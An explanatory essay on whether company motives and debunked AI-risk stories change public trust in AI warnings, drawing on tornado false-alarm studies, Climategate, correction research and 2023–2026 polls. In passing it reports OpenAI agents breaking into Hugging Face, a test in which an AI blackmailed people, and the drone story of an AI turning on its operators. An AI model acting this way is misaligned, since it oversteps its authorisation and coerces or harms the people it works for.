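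The donors' money is a reason to ask whether seemingly separate groups are independent, and whether the donors also hold shares in AI companies. But suspicion about donors is a different theory from regulatory capture. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement behind much of this funding, told Fortune that wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". He also noted that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the concerns the donors are paying to publicize.

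### Newport's dilemma

Newport developed the moral side of the motive argument in a *New York Times* op-ed on 17 June 2026, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*. "Doom trolling" is his name for AI companies frightening the public about their own products. On his website, in *Dear AI Companies*, Newport wrote that "When AI builds itself" had been the last straw. He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers existed.

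*Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (West Coast Stat Views, 2026) quotes the op-ed at length. Newport sees only two possibilities. If a company believes that its product has a real chance of causing a disaster, it must stop work at once and use all its resources to make others stop, and anything else would be "monstrous". If it doesn't believe this, it is "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders, which he considers just as bad.

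Someone could accept all of this and still not know whether AI is dangerous. A company that believes its warnings and keeps building may be behaving monstrously and still be right about the danger, which would give the public more reason to worry. Newport also argues separately that the danger of extinction is imaginary. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport wrote in September that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines and that larger language models won't be enough. Studying the companies' motives can't settle that claim about technology.

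Newport has also moved toward thinking that the companies are sincere. In June he told PBS that Silicon Valley culture explained the warnings better than any business strategy. By September, conversations with people connected to the companies had increasingly convinced him that a commitment to futurist ideas drove much of the companies' irresponsible behavior. He still thinks the belief is wrong and the behavior reckless, but if the companies sincerely believe their warnings, they are not inventing a danger to sell shares.

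The companies answer the moral charge by saying that others would build the technology anyway. In its June report, Anthropic favored slowing down "if it were possible", but suggested that it would have to keep going as long as the "least cautious" developers did. Altman used the same reasoning in his 2015 email about Google.

A careful company can have a good reason to join the race to build powerful AI, depending on how much its entry speeds up the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 20% if a careless company builds powerful AI first and 15% if a careful one does. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls to 17.5%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry, and this adds five percentage points to both figures, the average risk becomes 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful company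 had stayed out.

OpenAI's history suggests that the hurry can be considerable. Altman proposed the lab so that someone other than Google would develop advanced AI first, but it made Google move faster. According to Merchant, Google had held back a chatbot like ChatGPT partly because it feared a bad public reaction. After ChatGPT took off at the end of 2022, Google declared an internal "code red" and rushed out a competitor.

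Newport objects that no principle of product safety lets a company sell something harmful because a foreign rival sells it too. This is right about trucks, because a carmaker that stops selling a dangerous truck protects the people who would have bought it. It works less well for a disaster that would affect everyone no matter who caused it, since one company's withdrawal might not protect anybody. But pointing to rivals doesn't excuse the companies from Newport's other demand, that they lobby for everyone to stop. A company that says it would slow down if its rivals did should be pressing for rules that make them slow down, and the public can check whether it is.

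### Checking the warning itself

People who play down AI's dangers have financial interests too. Huang sells chips, and Sacks is a venture capitalist who wants light regulation. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, it would refute their reassurances as well as Amodei's warnings.

If a company profits from a warning, that is a good reason to want someone else to check it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute dismissed the Mythos announcement as "a marketing post". The announcement did help market the company, and outside tests later confirmed that the model was a large advance in exploiting software flaws. The announcement's marketing value was a reason to run those tests, but no one could have used it to predict the results.

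Nobody can test Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in the same way. A reader may fairly give it less weight because he works for Anthropic, but it makes more sense to ask him for his reasons and compare his figure with those of researchers who own no shares in an AI company than to assume that the true figure is zero.

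## How far a few corrections change opinion of a whole field

Debunked stories might change what the public thinks of AI risk even if they shouldn't, because a weak argument can still persuade people. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, for instance by telling some people the GPT-2 or Air Force drone story and then measuring how much they trust AI safety research. The closest evidence comes from studies of false tornado warnings and a climate science scandal, and from recent polls about AI.

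### Distrust of companies and belief in the danger

In September 2026, Politico surveyed more than 2,000 American adults. Only 26% thought AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that 63% saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Another 22% put the risk at very small or zero.

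By this measure, about a quarter of the public accepts the motive argument. Trust in the companies doesn't explain why the share isn't higher. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of the same month, found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even if everyone who saw a marketing stunt also distrusted the leaders, at least 48% of Americans distrust them but don't dismiss their warnings as a stunt. This figure is rough because it combines two polls with different questions. But the two attitudes are compatible, since a dangerous product is more worrying in the hands of people one doesn't trust. A walk-back that damages a company's reputation could therefore make some people more afraid of AI.

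The Politico poll's timing may have lowered the 26% figure. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic shortly before the poll, and his post about it drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Someone thinking of a researcher's resignation has less reason to suspect a sales trick than someone thinking of the Mythos announcement in April.

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, has slightly more direct evidence. In July and August 2026 it ran "dial tests", in which focus group members register their reactions while listening to a script. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this script fairly convincing but conservatives did not. A second script, which replaced the executives with the story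 of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, was much more persuasive.

Engagious didn't say how many people took part, changed other parts of the script between rounds, and was looking for a message that would win support for regulation, so the result is only suggestive. Still, it makes sense that a real incident would persuade people who don't care what executives think. Most participants had never heard of the break-in. If so many people missed one of the biggest AI stories of the summer, probably few of them know that OpenAI withheld a text generator in 2019, and a debunked story can't lower the trust of people who haven't heard it.

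### False alarms about tornadoes

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people become less likely to trust warnings, or to act on them, after false alarms. Nautilus reported that residents of Carnation, Washington, stopped evacuating after repeated false sirens. Researchers have looked for the same effect in tornado warnings because the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false, is about three quarters in the United States.

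Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. These are large effects, but casualty records don't show whether people ignored the warnings.

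In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 residents of 17 places within a month of severe weather there and asked what they had done. Where the local false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower. If 70% of people would otherwise have acted, about 66% would have done so at the higher ratio. The researchers urged caution about this result. Only 11% of the households they tried took part, and the 17 places may have differed in ways besides their false alarms.

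People also had little idea how often local warnings were false. Nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of these areas more than half the warnings were false. Their ratings did not predict whether they acted.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey in which people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust in the agency were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Perceptions of inaccuracy partly reflected the area's actual record of false alarms and missed events.

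The largest of these surveys contradicts the others. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states. On average, about 87% of tornado warnings in respondents' counties had been false, but respondents guessed less than 40%, and their guesses did not correlate with the actual rates. The actual rate also did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 8% for every ten percentage points in their estimate. Perhaps people who take shelter are more likely to notice when no tornado comes.

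| Study | Where the actual ratio was higher | Where people thought false alarms or errors were more common |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | More deaths and injuries | Not measured |
| Trainor and colleagues | Less protective action | No detectable effect on action |
| Ripberger and colleagues | People tended to think the system less accurate | Less trust, and less willingness to act |
| Lim and colleagues | No detectable effect on action | Slightly more protective action |

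The estimates by Lim and colleagues seem precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues found, at least in the Southeast, so small samples alone don't explain the disagreement. The two teams recruited people differently, and both relied on what respondents remembered doing. On this evidence, a cry-wolf effect is possible but not well established, even for a system that is wrong three times out of four.

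An experiment avoids some of these problems, because the researchers decide who receives the false alarms. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), 354 students played the manager of a road maintenance company. Each day they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Some of them received advice from a computer. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false alarms in the standard version, compared with 38 of 56 (68%) in another version. Students who received the nine extra false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions, though the researchers called the effect moderate.

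The standard advice was sound even though it was wrong most of the time, because at these costs salting is worth the money whenever the chance of frost is above 20%. Students who received very few false alarms made worse decisions than those who received the standard version. Telling people the probability of frost improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

This last finding may not carry over to AI. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past nights, but there is no such record for checking the probability given in a warning of human extinction, so people may trust it less.

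We can infer little about AI from the size of the tornado effects. People can see for themselves within hours whether a tornado warning was right. Counties in the surveys by Lim and colleagues averaged about 13 warnings in five years, so residents had many chances to learn from experience. A warning about AI may take years to settle, if it is ever settled, and most people will hear the outcome from a journalist or a critic. If residents misjudge the record of tornado warnings they lived through, they are unlikely to judge the record on AI accurately. Their beliefs about it probably depend heavily on which stories reach them.

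The warnings also differ in what people have to do in response. A household that takes shelter loses a few minutes, and Lim and colleagues found that people mostly felt relief and gratitude after a false alarm, with no increase in anger. If a false alarm had led to a long halt in AI development, some people would have lost a great deal, and they might have been less forgiving.

People disagree about what a false alarm is. About 41% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen. Another 35% described a warning that had no good basis, and a few of them mentioned lying. Critics and defenders of OpenAI disagree in much the same way about GPT-2.

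### Climategate

The tornado studies concern one agency that issues many warnings, whereas critics of AI safety research usually judge a whole field by a few embarrassing cases. Climate science has faced similar criticism. In November 2009, someone published emails stolen from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in England. Critics called the affair "Climategate" and said the emails showed scientists manipulating their results. Several inquiries later found no fraud, though some faulted the scientists for not being open enough with their data.

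The climate communication researcher Anthony Leiserowitz and his colleagues studied the effect on American opinion in a 2013 paper. Between national surveys in 2008 and in the weeks around New Year 2010, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and trust in scientists also fell. After considering other possible causes, including the recession, a cold winter and a decline in news coverage, the researchers concluded that the scandal had a significant effect but was not the only reason for the drop. Only a minority of Americans had followed the story, and about half of that group said it had reduced their trust in climate scientists.

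Whether people lost trust depended largely on their prior worldview. Those who did were mainly political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, who tend to dislike government interference and so had reason to dislike the policies that climate scientists' findings might support. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source of information about global warming. Research on other fields suggests that one scandal may do less damage than a poor overall record, since people trust psychology less after learning that many of its published findings did not hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments.

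The effect on belief seems to have faded, at least in part. By June 2010, the share who thought global warming was happening had recovered four points, to 61%. In 2014, William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith published a study of ten years of internet searches. Searches that suggested skepticism, such as ones for a global warming "hoax", rose sharply after the emails came out, and rose again around the time the UN's climate panel corrected a false claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Anderegg and Goldsmith found no effect that lasted more than a few months.

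However, searches measure curiosity better than trust. Someone who has made up their mind that climate scientists are dishonest has no reason to keep looking it up. Even a loss of trust that lasts only a few months could matter if lawmakers vote on a bill during that time.

If AI follows the same pattern, a debunked story will mostly reduce the trust of people who already disliked the warnings or the regulation that might follow from them, but it is less clear who those people are. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, and equal shares of both groups were almost certain of it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a much wider gap on AI risks in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious. Opinion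 on AI may be dividing along party lines, as opinion on climate change did, but the parties are still fairly close on the risk of extinction.

Climategate is also an imperfect comparison because the emails came from scientists at the center of their field, whereas the drone story and the ransomware figure came from outside AI safety research. But many people will remember only that a scary story about AI turned out to be false.

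### Corrected stories that go on frightening people

A correction may make people trust later warnings too little, but psychologists have also found an effect that works in the opposite direction. In the continued influence effect, a false claim keeps shaping people's reasoning after they have learned, and often accepted, that it was false.

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert showed in 1994 that people can keep relying on information after it has been corrected. Their readers saw a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a closet held oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain details such as the thick smoke, because they had no other explanation. When the reports gave another explanation, such as signs of arson, readers relied on the paint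 and gas much less.

Feelings can outlast a correction too. In experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Emily Thorson showed people a damaging claim about a politician and corrected it immediately. People who accepted the correction still thought less of the politician than people who had never seen the claim. Thorson called this a "belief echo".

A false claim usually has little effect on people's beliefs once it has been corrected. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riki Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with a total of 6,527 participants and found an average correlation of 0.05 between the corrected claim and people's later beliefs, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, and less well after a delay or when people had heard the claim several times.

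The correction of the drone story did well on two of these points, because it was quick and came from Hamilton himself. But many people had seen the story repeatedly by then, and although Hamilton said the simulation never happened, he still called its outcome plausible. A reader could stop believing in the simulation and still believe that armed drones tend to turn on their operators, which is the kind of reaction Jack Shanahan feared. Similarly, someone may forget the withdrawn 80% figure for ransomware and keep the impression that AI is behind most of it.

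GPT-2 is different because OpenAI never reported a false event. People may remember OpenAI as a lab frightened by its own program, or remember that nothing happened afterwards.

A debunked story can make someone both trust the speaker less and fear the technology more. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for any of these stories. Critics are right that such stories can damage the credibility of people who warn about AI, but they can't assume that the public ends up less afraid.

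### Public concern from 2023 to 2026

Americans' opinion of AI has moved in both directions since 2023. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share who expect AI to do more harm than good fell and then rose (Gallup, 2026). The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac found a large increase in that share between April 2025 and March 2026. Research!America (2026) asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about its risks, such as job losses and data abuse.

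| Poll | Answer | Share over time |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| Research!America | AI presents significant risks | About 33% in 2020, 49% in 2026 |

These figures are not enough to tell whether the corrections changed how concerned people were about AI. A critic would be guessing if they said concern fell after 2023 because people had seen through the drone story and that year's warnings of extinction, and so would a defender who said it rose in 2026 despite the comparisons of Mythos with GPT-2. Over the same years, many people used a chatbot for the first time, companies spent huge sums on AI, and people worried about their jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults,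 reported by Futurism in 2025, 71% feared that AI would put large numbers of people permanently out of work, a subject that none of the debunked stories is about.

Some of the distrust is also older than the disputes of 2026. In an August 2023 poll listed by the advocacy group Public Citizen, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, and 72% preferred to slow AI down. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, and reported that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. An AP-NORC poll in October put the share at 64%, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The polls worded their questions differently, so these figures can't show a trend.

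Wording makes an even bigger difference when pollsters ask about extinction. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, only 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Jain (2026) also reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, more than nine in ten of those who expect extinction care more about at least two other issues. Perhaps they don't quite believe it, or see nothing they could do about it. Either way, a correction could change what people tell a pollster without changing how they vote, and the reverse is also possible.

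People also worry more about misuse than about AI acting alone. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The drone story and the blackmail test are both about autonomous AI, so even if the public came to reject both completely, the more common fear of misuse would be unaffected.

The best experimental evidence on extinction warnings comes from three survey experiments published in 2025 by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. Some of the 10,800 participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. None were shown a correction afterwards. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried people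 more throughout.

This counts against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public, at least in the short term. It doesn't settle whether such talk distracts lawmakers, who have time to pass only so many bills. It also doesn't show how participants would have responded if the researchers had later told them that one of the headlines was false. Someone could test that quite cheaply by giving one group a correction and another group the same correction along with the number of similar warnings that had held up.

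### Officials and experts

Policymakers may respond to corrections differently from the public, because they can ask for briefings and sometimes test a model themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and policymakers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Respondents included former senior defense officials and retired generals, and 93% had worked on AI policy in some way. The survey began soon after critics compared Mythos with GPT-2 and closed before the news about Hugging Face.

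*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) found that more than half of respondents put the risk of people losing control of AI and causing a potential catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. Seventy percent said AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons development. These experienced people had evidently not concluded that AI warnings were empty. But the group was not a random sample, and "at or above" includes people who considered the risk just about acceptable. Nobody had asked them the same questions before Mythos, so the survey can't show whether the dispute changed their minds.

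The Trump administration's change of tone after Mythos suggests that officials can set aside their doubts about a speaker when they have other evidence, such as their own use of the model, but most voters don't have such evidence.

Officials may also react more strongly than the public to a walk-back. When *AI 2027*'s main author pushed his forecast back in 2025, few voters probably noticed, but it angered the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. An official who has repeated a forecast to colleagues, or planned around it, loses some credibility when the forecaster changes it. Krishnan is only one example, but a few people in his position can influence AI policy more than a shift of several points in a national poll can.
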